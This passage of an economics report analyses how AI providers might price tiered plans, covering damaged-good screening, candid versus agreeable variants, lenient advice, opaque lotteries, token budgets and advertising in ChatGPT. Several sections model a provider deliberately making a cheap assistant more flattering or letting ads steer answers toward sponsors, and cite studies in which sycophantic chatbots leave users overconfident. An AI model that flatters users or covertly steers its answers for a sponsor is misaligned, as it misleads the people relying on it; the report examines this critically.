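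With more than two types, a damaged version can bring in new customers and still hurt some of the old ones. Suppose there are 40 high types, 30 low types, and 30 users in between who value the full version at $60 and the damaged one at $45. A provider with one version would charge $60, serve the high and middle users, and earn $4,200. The best menu again charges $85 and $35, and earns $5,500. Low types now buy the damaged version instead of nothing, and middle users switch to it and gain $10 each. But each high type pays $25 more, so the menu isn't a Pareto improvement, even though the total value to users and provider rises by $600. Varian also notes that the conditions for a Pareto improvement become much stricter when there are many classes of customer.

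Varian suggests judging such menus by whether they reach people who would otherwise go without. If they do, they probably raise total welfare, and if not, they lower it. The rule is useful for AI plans, but applying it means guessing what the provider would sell if it couldn't degrade anything. Having millions of users on a free or cheap plan doesn't show that a menu passes the test, because without degradation those users might have had a better plan at the same price.

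### How good the best version is

In the examples so far, the quality of the full version is fixed. But a provider that can't sell damaged versions may invest less in its best one. Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, study a seller that pays to develop a top version and can then copy or degrade it for free. Since copies cost nothing, giving everyone the top version would be efficient. The monopolist instead develops a top version that is worse than the efficient one, and gives some users an even worse version.

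In Dall'Ara and Sartori's model, a version of quality q is worth g(q) + θq to a user. The first part is the same for everyone and corresponds to basic tasks, which matter about equally to all users. The second grows with the user's taste, θ, and corresponds to advanced tasks, which matter far more to some users than to others. If only the second part exists, damaging a version lowers its value by the same proportion for every user, and the seller offers a single version. Users with a positive virtual value get it, and the rest get nothing. If the first part dominates, the seller again offers one version, but to everybody. Between these two cases, the seller offers damaged versions as well.

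Most of the paper's graphs assume that tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, g(q) is √q and developing quality q costs q²/2. The efficient quality is then 1, but the monopolist develops a top version of quality 0.65 and gives the 19% of users with the weakest tastes degraded versions, with quality as low as 0.25. If a regulator banned degraded versions, everyone would get the top version. Its quality would fall slightly, to 0.63, but its price would fall from about 0.86 to 0.79, so no user would be worse off.

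A ban on degrading versions can hurt some users. Dall'Ara and Sartori prove that whenever the seller would have degraded something, a ban lowers the quality of the best version and increases the share of users who get an undamaged one. But the seller may set a price that the users with the weakest tastes won't pay, and those users then lose even the degraded version.

### What the model assumes

All of these results require market power. If rivals could supply the full version at the same cost, they would undercut the $85 price, and no one would buy a damaged version for $35.

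Making the cheaper option worse also works only if each user buys for themselves alone. Reselling a whole subscription achieves little because everyone can already buy at the listed price, and Mussa and Rosen even assume that the seller can't prevent resale in other markets. Sharing is a bigger problem for the seller. Three low types who split an $85 subscription would each pay about $28 for something worth $40 to them, and would abandon the damaged version. Maskin and Riley point out that buyers can similarly defeat quantity discounts by banding together or using a middleman, though this takes coordination. An AI provider can make sharing harder by limiting how much each account may use.

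The simpler model also assumes that the seller can commit to its prices. In Hahn's analysis of durable goods, buyers who value the product less may expect the price of the full version to fall later, which gives the seller another reason to sell them a damaged version now. The damage is then more likely to reduce welfare, because some of these buyers would otherwise have waited and bought the full version. Hahn treats renting as equivalent to commitment, so the simpler model should fit monthly subscriptions better than software that users buy once.

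Finally, users must know what each version is worth to them. In the earlier example, proportional damage was never profitable, and it left a version worth $80 to high types and $32 to low types. If low types don't notice the damage, they will still pay $40 for that version. High types, who do notice, would gain $40 by switching to it, so the provider can charge $60 for the full version. With 30 high types and 70 low types, the menu now earns 30 × 60 + 70 × 40 = $4,600, more than the $4,000 from one version, and each low type pays $8 more than the damaged version is worth to them. McAfee's condition therefore has to hold for perceived values, and a provider can profitably damage the cheaper version in many more ways if users of that version can't detect the damage.

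*Information Intermediaries in Monopolistic Screening* (Kyriazis and Lou, 2026) shows that a small reduction in an adviser's bias can leave buyers worse off, because the seller redesigns its menu in response. In the paper's model, buyers don't know how much they value quality and rely on an adviser, such as a review site, that cares about their surplus but also favours high-end products. If the adviser's bias is strong enough, the seller offers one version and buyers end up with no surplus. As the bias shrinks, the seller adds cheaper versions. Buyers still do better with a nearly unbiased adviser than with a very biased one.

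## Does the reasoning still hold when variants differ in values, not quality?

A seller makes its cheap version worse to deter people from buying it instead of the expensive one. But if users disagree about which variant is best, many won't want to switch, so the provider may have nobody to deter by degrading a variant.

Suppose a provider sells three variants, Thorough, Balanced and Terse, and each costs $2 per user per month to run. Every user would pay $20 a month for the variant that suits them and less for the other two. If the provider charges $20 for all three, each user buys the variant that suits them, and the provider makes a profit of $18 per user. That is the whole surplus, so no other menu could earn more. If the provider made Terse worse, so that Terse users valued it at only $17, it would have to cut the price of Terse to $17. It couldn't raise the other two prices to compensate,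 because their buyers already pay full value and weren't tempted by Terse.

Tan proves the same result for a complete line of variants. If all users value their ideal variant equally and all variants cost the same to provide, the seller does best by charging a single price, and every user gets their ideal variant. The argument can fail if variants cost different amounts to provide, if some users would pay more than others, or if the menu is missing some variants.

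### When some variants cost more to supply

On Tan's line from basic to advanced variants, a user whose ideal point is θ, and who buys variant y at price p, gets

v(θ) − k·m(|y − θ|) − p

Here v(θ) is what the ideal variant is worth to that user. The function m converts mismatch into harm, and k measures how much users care about fit. Supplying variant y costs the seller c·y.

In the paper's numerical example, ideal points are spread evenly from 0 to 1, m(z) is z²/2, k is 3 and c is 0.75. With these values, an efficient planner leaves a gap of a quarter of the line, so someone with an ideal of 0.5 would get the variant at 0.25.

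A seller also has to think about information rent. Let α(θ) be the variant that type θ gets, and u(θ) the surplus that type θ keeps. Tan shows that surplus changes from one type to the next at the rate

u′(θ) = v′(θ) − k · ∂/∂θ m(|α(θ) − θ|)

Two users with neighbouring ideal points could each buy the variant the other buys, so their surpluses can differ only by the difference in what that variant is worth to each of them. This difference depends on how much extra value the more demanding user places on having a suitable model at all, and on how much worse the neighbour's variant fits that user.

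If everyone values their ideal variant equally, v′ is zero and only fit matters. The efficient variant for the user at 0.5 is at 0.25, but the poor fit makes it worth about 0.09 less to them than their ideal, so the seller would have to price it 0.09 below what an ideal variant is worth. Users whose ideal is 0.25 would then get their perfect variant at the same discount, although they would have paid full price. The mismatch therefore creates information rent, which the seller avoids by selling the user at 0.5 their exact ideal at full price, even though this costs 0.19 more to supply than the efficient variant and is worth only 0.09 more to them.

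So with horizontal differences alone, the seller gives users a better fit than is efficient. Users don't benefit, since most of them pay the full value of their variant. Those with expensive needs are most at risk of being turned away. If an ideal variant were worth 0.6 to everyone, the seller would turn away users with ideal points above 0.8, while the planner would turn away only those above 0.925.

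### When demanding users would also pay more

The answer often matters more to people with demanding tasks. Tan represents this by setting v(θ) equal to θ, so users with more advanced ideal variants value those variants more. The first term in the equation for u′ is then 1 instead of 0, and the seller's incentives reverse.

Demanding users are now the ones who earn information rent. They value almost any working variant more than undemanding users do, so a basic variant at a basic price may tempt them. It tempts them less if it fits them worse, so mismatch now reduces information rent, and the seller uses more mismatch than is efficient. The table shows which variant each user gets in the example. The third column assumes that an ideal variant is worth at least 0.75 to everyone, which is enough for the seller to serve them all.

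| User's ideal | Efficient variant | Seller's choice if all would pay the same | Seller's choice if demanding users would pay more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | not served |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The basic variant goes mostly to the wrong users. An efficient allocation would give it to users with ideal points up to 0.25. But the seller charges about 0.14 for it, and the users who buy it have ideal points between about 0.21 and 0.42. Most of them should get a more advanced variant under the efficient allocation. The basic variant fits a user with an ideal point of 0.1 well and costs nothing to supply, but that user would pay only 0.085 and so goes without. Tan proves that some of this crowding out always occurs when willingness to pay rises with the ideal point in this way.

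The participation constraint limits how badly the seller can treat users. Without it, the seller would give the user at 0.6 the basic variant too. But that variant is worth only 0.06 to this user, who would leave rather than pay 0.14 for it. The seller therefore has to improve the fit for users in the middle of the line, and those between about 0.51 and 0.92 just break even. This problem doesn't arise with ordinary quality differences, because a user with a stronger taste for quality gets more out of any version than a user with a weaker one.

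A seller may offer some users a bad fit even when costs don't differ. If c is zero, the seller could give everyone their ideal at no expense, and it does so when all users would pay the same. But if demanding users would pay more, the user at 0.6 still gets 0.27, the user at 0.8 gets 0.60, and only the user at the top gets their ideal. The bad fit saves the seller nothing, so these variants are the horizontal counterpart of damaged goods.

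When everyone would pay the same, stronger disagreement between users (a higher k) lowers the seller's profit, because any mismatch requires a bigger discount. When demanding users would pay more, a higher k makes them less willing to choose a basic variant. The seller then serves more people, and if costs are zero, it always earns more.

Small and large AI models fit Tan's assumptions fairly well. Larger models cost more to run, and a company debugging its payment system will usually pay more than someone drafting an invitation. But Tan's economic model assumes a perfect link between needs and willingness to pay. A graduate student with hard proofs and little money is an exception. The more such users there are, the less the seller can rely on a variant's poor fit with users' needs to separate out those who would pay more. Tan leaves the case of an imperfect link to later research.

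### A candid variant and an agreeable one

When variants differ in manner or values, neither obviously costs more to provide, since a provider can produce both from one model with different training or instructions. The zero-cost case therefore applies, and the provider's motive to degrade a variant depends on whether people who prefer one variant would also pay more than those who prefer another.

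People differ in which manner they prefer. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. The experiment did not measure how much they would pay, so the numbers below are invented.

A provider has 30 professionals and 70 casual users, and no running costs. Their monthly values are:

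| | Professionals | Casual users |
|---|---|---|
| Candid variant | $100 | $35 |
| Agreeable variant | $70 | $40 |
| Agreeable variant with added flattery | $45 | $38 |

The two groups disagree about which of the original variants is better, so the difference is horizontal. The provider would like to charge $100 for the candid variant and $40 for the agreeable one. But a professional could then gain $30 by buying the agreeable variant instead. To prevent this, the provider has to cut the price of the candid variant to $70, and it earns 30 × $70 + 70 × $40 = $4,900.

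Now the provider makes the agreeable variant flatter its users more, which bothers professionals much more than casual users. The price of the agreeable variant falls to $38, and a professional who bought it would come out only $7 ahead. The provider can therefore charge $93 for the candid variant, and it earns 30 × 93 + 70 × 38 = $5,450. Each professional loses $23, although the candid variant itself has not changed. Casual users come out even, as before. In total, the professionals lose $690 and the provider gains $550. The remaining $140 is the drop in what the agreeable variant is worth to casual users.

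If professionals had valued the original agreeable variant at only $30, the provider would have gained nothing by degrading it. It could have charged $100 and $40 from the start and earned $5,800, because no professional would have paid $40 for something worth $30 to them. Degradation is profitable only when the users who would pay more don't dislike the cheaper variant enough to avoid it anyway.

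The same arithmetic gives a general test for two groups. Suppose some change lowers the value of the agreeable variant by D for each professional and by d for each casual user. The provider loses d on each casual user, and can raise the price of the candid variant by D − d. As long as professionals are still tempted to switch, the change is profitable if

(share of users who are professionals) × D > d

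When 30% of users are professionals, a change to the agreeable variant raises revenue only if it hurts a professional more than 3.3 times as much as a casual user. The flattery meets this condition because it costs a professional $25 and a casual user $2. Slower answers might not meet it. If the delay cost a professional $10 and a casual user $5, adding it to the original agreeable variant would reduce revenue by $200.

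*Costly Multidimensional Screening* (2021) also distinguishes between kinds of damage, such as making customers wait, and works out when a seller should use each. *The Simple Economics of Optimal Bundling* (2022) repeats a related result that a seller with a fixed menu can gain from burdens such as queues and coupons only if they weigh more heavily on users who would pay more.

In *Screening with Tolls and Damages*, Tokarski (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a designer that allocates two kinds of goods to maximise welfare, not profit. If people differ only in how much they value one of the goods, the designer never gains from damaging it. If they differ in how much they value both, damage can help, and is more likely to when people who value one good highly also tend to value the other highly. The example fits this pattern when professionals value both original variants more than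 casual users do. When professionals value the agreeable variant at $30, neither the pattern nor the case for damage holds.

The variant at risk of being degraded is the one that lower-paying users prefer, whether that is the candid or the warm one. If the users who would pay most wanted warmth, perhaps for companionship, the provider would have a reason to spoil the candid variant, for example by making it needlessly rude. If those who prefer candour and those who prefer warmth would pay the same, the provider could charge both groups full price and leave both variants alone.

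Flattery also differs from delay in that the people it harms may not notice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared a baseline chatbot with one made more sycophantic. The sycophantic chatbot reduced people's errors on objective tasks by less, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. It still made people more certain of their answers. If casual users in the example overlooked the damage, the provider could charge $40 and $95 and earn $5,650.

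### Advice that errs in one direction

The example assumes that flattery hurts professionals much more than casual users. Research on selling information suggests how that could happen. *Markets for Information* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2018) describes a result the two proved with Alex Smolin about a seller whose customers privately hold different beliefs. Information is valuable to a customer only if it might change what they do, so a seller can withhold the part that would change one group's decisions while leaving most of what matters to another.

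Suppose an AI model assesses business plans, and a correct decision is worth $100 more than a wrong one. Investors think 60% of the plans they see are unsound, so without advice they reject them all and are right 60% of the time. Founders think their plan has an 80% chance of being sound, so without advice they go ahead. A fully accurate assessment is therefore worth $40 to an investor and $20 to a founder.

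The provider could also offer a lenient variant that approves every sound plan but rejects only half of the unsound ones. A founder who follows it expects to be right 90% of the time instead of 80%, so it is worth $10 to a founder. An investor who follows it approves the 40% of plans that are sound and rejects half of the rest, so the investor expects to be right 70% of the time. Rejecting every plan would be right 60% of the time, so the lenient variant is worth only $10 to an investor as well.

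Leniency thus costs the investor $30 and the founder $10. The investor loses more because investors need to know which plans they can safely back, and they learn little from a lenient variant's approval. Founders need warnings, and they still get half of them.

With 50 investors and 50 founders, the provider earns $2,000 from the accurate variant alone, whether it charges everyone $20 or only investors $40. With both variants, it can charge $40 and $10 and earn $2,500, because investors gain nothing by switching to the cheap one. If the cheap variant were damaged more crudely, so that it was wrong 10% of the time in both directions, it would be worth $10 to founders but $30 to investors. The provider would then have to cut the accurate variant's price to $20 to keep investors on it, and revenue would fall to $1,500.

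Bergemann and Bonatti report that this holds generally when there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions. Each customer's product makes at most one kind of error, and the seller never gains from adding unbiased noise. Their example is Undisclosed Debt Monitoring, a service from the credit bureau Equifax that warns lenders about a borrower's new debts. Its Basic, Plus and Premium versions differ only in how many kinds of warning sign they report. A lender who uses Basic and grants loans unless warned will never turn away a safe borrower, but will approve some risky ones.

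Leniency works as damage in the example only because investors and founders have opposite defaults. Suppose investors also went ahead by default and thought that 40% of plans were unsound. The accurate variant would still be worth $40 to them, but the lenient one would be worth $20. Leniency would then halve the value for both groups, and a provider never profits from damage that cuts value by the same proportion for both.

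The form of the damage also depends on what customers privately know. In *Screening Frontiers* (2026), customers share the same initial beliefs but face different decisions. If the decisions of higher types depend more sensitively on the facts, the best menu consists of signals that are sometimes the truth and sometimes pure noise. If they depend less sensitively, the seller should offer only full information. *Selling Information* (2018) considers customers with a rich set of possible actions. The best menu then contains a continuum of products, each revealing one of the seller's findings perfectly and another only in part. This case may be closer to an AI adviser, whose users rarely face a yes-or-no choice. In *Selling Information to a Competitor* (2025), the best menu can again consist of products with one-sided errors, which are always right in at least one state.

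*Is Selling Complete Information (Approximately) Optimal?* (2022) restates a 2018 result that every optimal menu contains a fully informative option, so someone still gets the undamaged product. If screening were the reason an assistant was overly approving, that behavior would therefore be less surprising on a cheap plan than on the most expensive one.

The theory fits AI variants less closely than it fits credit reports. Equifax sells answers to one question, and a lender leans the same way on most loans. A chatbot user may be too fond of their own novel and too suspicious of a landlord's contract, so a variant that approves too much would spoil some of their decisions and barely affect others. The theory also assumes that customers know how often each product errs, but few people know how often their chatbot has approved a bad plan. And a provider that trained a lenient variant couldn't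 control its error rate as precisely as Equifax can remove a warning sign from a report.

### Selling a variant at random

Even when all users would pay the same for their ideal variant, a gap in the menu can give the provider a reason to sell some of them one that suits them poorly. Suppose the menu has only two variants, one candid and one agreeable, at opposite ends of a line one unit long. Users' tastes are spread evenly along the line, and each user values a variant at $100 minus $40 times its distance from their taste. The variants cost nothing to run. The provider charges $80 for each, which is the most a user in the middle would pay for either.

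The provider can earn more by adding a third option at $80 that assigns the buyer one of the two variants at random. Economists call this an opaque product, and some travel sites similarly sell hotel rooms without naming the hotel until the customer has paid. A 50/50 lottery is worth $80 to every user, because the closer a user's preferences are to one variant, the further they are from the other. The provider can now raise the price of each named variant to $90. The half of users with stronger preferences pay it, and the half nearer the middle take the lottery. Average revenue rises from $80 to $85 per user.

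Users lose more than the provider gains. Their average surplus falls from $10 to $2.50, partly because prices rise and partly because people in the middle often get the variant they like less. *Opaque Selling* (Anderson and Celik, 2019) shows that no one likes the lottery best when prices are equal, so a planner who could set prices at cost would never use it. A monopolist that would otherwise sell both variants and serve everyone always gains from adding a lottery. Lotteries can still raise welfare if they bring in people the monopolist would otherwise leave out.

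In *The Market for Surprises*, Balestrieri, Izmalkov and Leao (2021) work out the most profitable menu for a seller of two products when users' tastes are spread evenly between them. If the products are valuable enough to everyone, the seller offers both, and adds a single 50-50 lottery between them if a user's loss grows at a constant or slowing rate as the product gets further from their taste. If the products are worth little, it sells only the two products themselves, without a lottery. In between, it may offer lotteries that sometimes deliver nothing.

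A provider could also add a balanced variant in the middle. Nobody would then be more than a quarter of the line from a variant, and the provider could charge everyone $90. That is $5 more per user than the lottery brings in, so the lottery is attractive only if a third variant would cost more than $5 per user to develop and maintain. Adding a new manner to an existing model probably costs little, which weakens this motive for offering a lottery in the case of AI.

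However, a provider that can easily adjust its variants can also move the existing ones further apart. *Opaque Selling with Endogenous Product Characteristics* (Hoover, 2026) models a seller that chooses both the positions and the prices of its two products. In this model, lotteries always raise profit and reduce consumer surplus, and they generally lead the seller to choose more extreme products. For an AI provider, that would mean making the candid variant harsher and the agreeable one more flattering.

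The nearest existing AI product gives a discount, as in the theory, to users who don't insist on a particular model. According to GitHub's *Copilot CLI auto model selection routes based on task* (2026), paying users of its coding assistant get 10% off model costs if they choose "Auto", which lets GitHub pick the model. But Auto chooses according to the task and which models are available, not by lottery, and GitHub says its own evaluations found no loss of quality. GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection* adds that users of its chat product can see which model gave each answer and can override the choice. On Copilot's free plan, Auto is the only option.

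A true lottery would also need buyers to trust the odds. Anderson and Celik point out that if one product is cheaper to supply, the seller will be tempted to deliver it every time. Buyers will expect this, so the lottery will fail unless the seller can commit to the odds or has too little of the cheaper product to supply everyone. GitHub charges for Auto at the published rate of whichever model it picks, which reduces the temptation. A flat monthly subscription with a hidden model leaves the temptation in place. Candid and agreeable variants that cost the same to supply would avoid the problem, but users could repeat a question until they got the variant they wanted.

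## What do models of AI pricing predict for cheap and ad-supported plans?

Most sellers described so far offer a few ready-made versions, but AI providers also sell computing by the amount, and OpenAI has shown ads on ChatGPT's cheaper plans since February 2026. Two recent models cover these cases. The first predicts that light users get less computing than would be efficient, or none at all. The second predicts that advertising leads providers to serve some of the excluded users, partly at the expense of people who pay to avoid ads.

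### Selling a budget of tokens

AI models process text in tokens, which are chunks of a few characters, and each token uses some of the provider's computing power. In *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, Bergemann and colleagues study a provider that sells token budgets, which users divide among their tasks as they like. A user's type is again a set of values for accuracy, one for each task.

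The paper shows that a single number can stand in for all these values if accuracy responds to extra tokens in the same proportion on every task. In the version of February 2025, Bergemann and colleagues derived this number for one particular formula for accuracy:

θ = ( ∫ wᵢ^(1/(1 − k)) di )^(1 − k)

Here wᵢ is the value a user places on accuracy in task i, and k measures how strongly accuracy responds to tokens. In the paper's worked example, k is ½, so four times the tokens give twice the accuracy, and θ is the square root of the average squared value. A user who values a quarter of the tasks at 1 and the rest at 0 has a θ of 0.5, the same as a user who values every task at 0.5. The first user uses all their tokens on the tasks they value, while the second spreads them across every task. Both would pay the same amount for any token budget, so they choose the same plan.

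The provider then faces Mussa and Rosen's problem, with the size of the budget in place of quality. In the worked example, a user with a θ of 0.5 gets a quarter of the efficient number of tokens. The 56% of users with a θ below one third get nothing.

The two versions of the paper differ in how the provider charges. In the 2025 version, users choose among plans with a fixed fee and a price per token. The price per token is twice the cost for a user at 0.5 and equal to the cost for the user at the top. According to the abstract, heavier users pay higher markups, but under the formulas they pay lower markups per token. In the 2026 version, users commit to a total spend and receive a budget for buying tokens at cost.

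The provider then profits by charging more for the budget than the tokens in it cost. If the 2025 example used such contracts, with $100 as its unit of money, the user at 0.5 would pay about $21 for tokens that cost the provider $6. A user at 0.67 would pay $50 for tokens that cost $25, so larger budgets would be better value.

### Fewer answers or worse ones?

In this model, the provider supplies each level of accuracy as cheaply as it can, so the small token budget that light users get is not a damaged good. There is still a quality distortion, because for the user at 0.5, a little more accuracy would be worth twice what it would cost to supply.

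A small budget can mean fewer answers or worse ones, depending on how users spread it. In the 2025 formula, the first tokens spent on a task are so valuable that users never drop a task. A user with a quarter of the efficient budget therefore gives each task a quarter of the tokens, and every answer is half as accurate. With a limit on messages, a user who reaches the limit loses whole answers instead.

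Suppose someone has ten questions a day, one worth $10 and the others worth $1 each. A plan with five full-quality messages is worth $14 to them, because they can ask the $10 question first. A plan with unlimited messages but answers worth half as much is worth $9.50. A message limit therefore lets users keep full quality for the questions they value most.

For the same reason, a quantity limit may be a poor way to steer people to a better plan. A professional who asks one question a day, worth $10 to them, loses nothing under the five-message limit but loses $5 under the weaker model. A provider worried about such customers has a reason to lower quality instead. Bergemann and colleagues noted that in January 2025, OpenAI's higher ChatGPT tiers offered both better models and more requests.

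The 2026 version extends the analysis to several differentiated models. If users could spend a budget on any model at cost, even a light user could buy a few answers from the best one. Reserving the best model for higher tiers removes that option.

Bergemann and colleagues also find that when a proprietary leader competes with open-source models, the competition changes both how much computing each user gets and which users the leader serves. Users can fall back on an open model, so the leader has to leave them at least as well off as that model would. *State of AI* (2026) reports that on OpenRouter, open models dominate cheap, high-volume work, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are expensive and heavily used. Even large price differences did not fully shift demand to cheaper models. This suggests that open models protect people with simple tasks more than people with demanding ones.

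### Letting advertisers pay

The token model can't explain why a provider would serve people who pay nothing. Advertising can. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, study a monopolist that chooses three things for every plan: its quality q, its advertising intensity α (from 0 to 1) and its price T. A user with taste θ gets θ·g(q, α) − T, where g is effective quality, the part of the model's capability that remains useful to someone who also gets the ads. In the main version of the model,

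g(q, α) = q(1 − δα)

and each user brings in advertising revenue of

R(q, α) = λqα + r(α − α²/2)

A full load of ads reduces the plan's usefulness by a share δ. The first part of the revenue rises with quality, assuming a more capable model can match ads better to what people want. The second part doesn't depend on quality, and grows more slowly as the ads become more intense.

The table compares the best menus with and without advertising. It uses values from one of the paper's graphs: δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2, r = 0.15, quality costs of q²/2, and tastes spread evenly from 0 to 1.

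| Taste for quality | Subscriptions only | With advertising | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.25 | no service | ads, but nothing useful | none |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | no service | useful service, full ads | gain |
| 0.50 to 0.67 | ad-free service | more capable model, full ads | gain |
| 0.67 to 0.85 | ad-free service | less capable model, some ads | lose |
| above 0.85 | ad-free service | same service, higher price | lose |

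A quarter of users get useful service only because of advertising. A third are worse off, including people who never see an ad. The most demanding user pays about 0.79 instead of 0.75 for an identical plan. Users as a group lose about a sixth of their surplus, but the provider gains more than they lose. Ji and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the combined total for users and the provider rises whenever the best menu includes an ad-free plan.

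### Why ads on one plan raise the price of another

The two-type example from the discussion of Mussa and Rosen shows how this happens. In that example, low types value each unit of quality at $6 and high types at $8. Suppose the provider can put ads on the cheap plan that bring in $5 per user but make the plan a quarter less useful.

| | No ads | Ads, same quality | Ads, new quality |
|---|---|---|---|
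| Quality of cheap plan | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Effective quality of cheap plan | 4 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Price of cheap plan | $24 | $18 | $13.50 |
| Profit per low type, including ads | $16 | $15 | $14 |
| Price of ad-free plan | $56 | $58 | $59.50 |
| Profit per high type | $24 | $26 | $27.50 |
| Profit from one of each | $40 | $41 | $41.50 |

The provider loses money on the people who see the ads, since the ads bring in $5 and reduce the price of the cheap plan by $6. But they also reduce what a high type could gain by switching to the cheap plan from $8 to $6, so the provider can charge $2 more for the ad-free plan. The provider then lowers the quality of the cheap plan, because the ads waste a quarter of the quality it supplies, and raises the ad-free price again. The quality of the ad-free plan stays at 8 throughout.

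The price of the ad-free plan can rise even if the cheap plan gets a more capable model. If the ads earned $1.50 per unit of quality instead of a flat $5, the provider would raise the cheap plan's quality from 4 to 4.5. Its effective quality would still fall, to about 3.4, and the ad-free plan would cost about $57. So a better model in an ad-supported plan doesn't by itself show that users of that plan, or of any other, are better off.

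### Limits on advertising and cheaper computing

A regulator's cap on the intensity of ads would help everyone who sees them if quality stayed fixed, but it would also weaken the provider's incentive to supply quality. Ji and colleagues give an example in which a full load of ads removes 90% of a plan's usefulness and advertising revenue depends heavily on quality (λ is 0.5). With no limit, a user in the middle of the range gets a model of quality 0.5, but its effective quality, after the loss from ads, is 0.05. With a cap at 78% of the full load, the provider reduces quality to 0.39 but effective quality more than doubles, to 0.12, while with a ban this user gets nothing.

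Better cheap plans also help users on more expensive plans, because the provider has to leave them more surplus to stop them from switching. Total consumer surplus in the example is 0.032 with no limit on ads, 0.042 with a ban and 0.049 with the cap. This result depends on ads being very harmful. With the milder values used in the table of winners and losers, a slight cap would hurt users overall, because some would lose useful service. A ban would still leave users overall better off than no limit, though not those who gained from advertising.

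Cheaper computing has more uniform effects. The provider supplies better models and shows no more ads than before, and no user ends up worse off. Ads do more damage to a better answer, so the provider removes them from more plans. With the milder values, halving the cost of quality would raise the share of users with ad-free service from 15% to 22%. Advertising revenue can still rise, because the remaining ads appear beside better answers. In a variant of the model where extra quality adds less and less to the value of ads, the same halving raised revenue by 3.6%.

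If ad revenue rose steeply enough with model quality, the provider would stop offering a menu. In a version of the pricing model with three types of user and a ceiling on quality, a steeper rise in ad revenue first leads the provider to offer a useful free plan, and eventually to give everyone the best model for free, with full ads. That last outcome would require advertisers to pay more for extra quality than any user would.

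### Nuisance or steering

Whether ads raise the price of the ad-free plan depends on how they harm users. Like other damage, ads that bother everyone equally don't help the provider. If ads in the two-type example made the cheap plan worth $6 a month less to every user, its price would fall to $18 while the ad-free plan stayed at $56, and $5 of advertising revenue would not make up for the lower price.

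A labelled banner ad under a recipe is probably close to a plain nuisance. Advertising becomes an alignment difference when it changes the answer, for instance by moving a sponsor's product up in a comparison. That harms people in proportion to how much they rely on the answer, which is the assumption behind g(q, α). Ads can also make the assistant less useful without changing any answer, if users trust it less or withhold details that an advertiser might exploit.

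Steering is also easier to overlook than a banner ad. Suppose it made a cheap plan of quality 4 a quarter less useful, and only high types noticed. The provider could then keep that plan at $24 and charge the full $64 for the ad-free one.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that ads "do not influence ChatGPT's answers", that they run on separate systems from the chat model, and that advertisers cannot shape or rank responses. The ads are labeled and normally appear below the answer. They may appear on the Free plan and on Go, which cost $8 a month in the US at the start of the ad test, according to Pitchonnet's *ChatGPT rolls out ad testing for US Free and Go plan users*. Plus, Pro and the business and education plans have no ads.

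Free ChatGPT users who accept fewer messages to avoid ads also lose access to some tools, such as image generation and deep research. OpenAI says that turning ads off doesn't change how ChatGPT answers. If so, free users choose between ads and tighter limits, and get answers of the same quality either way.

Depending on the user's settings, OpenAI uses past chats as well as the current one to choose ads, but it does not show chats to advertisers. It keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) prohibit advertisers from imitating ChatGPT's appearance or voice in a way that could make an ad seem part of the product.

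These terms rule out steering, but OpenAI has a financial incentive to do it. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that advertising had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. In most campaigns, advertisers bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases, so an answer that nudged readers towards a sponsor could earn OpenAI money. The company also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. So far, its new formats have mostly added places for ads. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI confirmed a test of ads that appear while ChatGPT is processing a prompt.

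Users' reactions are harder to judge. In March OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from the first weeks of the test, but gave no figures. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin, Lin and Zhang (2026) in which labelling a product as advertising made the AI seem less neutral and so reduced trust in it, even though users had asked for that kind of product. They also cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, 27% of whom said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation.

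Users may object less to hidden ads than to labeled ones. In a chatbot experiment with 179 people by Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), participants struggled to identify the ads and sometimes preferred answers that contained them. Together with Qin and colleagues' result, this suggests that users may value a plan less when it labels ads honestly, but not when it steers them. A provider that cared only about perceived value would then have an incentive to hide ads rather than label them.

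### What the predictions rest on

Advertising improves access in Ji and colleagues' model only because better answers make ads more valuable. If answer quality had no effect on ad value (λ = 0), the provider would still show ads to the less demanding half of users, but would give them nothing useful. Google and Microsoft report using the content of AI conversations to choose ads, which makes a positive λ plausible. But Ji and colleagues assume a positive λ, and the studies they review don't measure how much ad revenue an improvement in quality brings.

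Ji and colleagues' model also assumes that a single taste determines both how much a user values good answers and how much ads harm that user. Real users could differ on each separately. A student with little money may depend heavily on unbiased answers, and a well-paid engineer may not mind ads. If there were many such users, the link between ads on the cheap plan and the price of the ad-free plan would be weaker. Ji and colleagues leave open the case where the two tastes are independent.

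They also assume that the provider is a monopolist and keeps to the advertising intensity it announced. The second assumption is weakest for steering, because users can count banners but can't easily check whether sponsors influence answers. To allow for competition, the paper gives the provider a direct interest in its users' surplus. Prices still move in opposite directions, but this version leaves out rivals that could undercut an expensive ad-free plan.

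If advertisers start paying more per view and nothing else changes, partly ad-supported plans should become cheaper and ad-free plans more expensive. This prediction can be tested, but not with ChatGPT's price history alone, because models, computing costs and competition have been changing at the same time.

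## Have software and AI companies deliberately degraded versions?

Computer and software makers have several times sold products they had deliberately made worse, and outsiders found out by examining the products. AI companies also sell weaker versions, but it is much harder to establish why an AI model is weaker.

### Printers, processors and operating systems

In 1990 IBM released the LaserPrinter E, a much cheaper version of its laser printer that ran at half the speed. *PC Magazine* discovered that the two machines were identical except for a few extra chips that slowed the cheaper one down. The printer is one of Deneckere and McAfee's main examples of a damaged good. It is an unusually clear example because the slower printer had all the faster one's parts and more, so it can't have cost less to build.

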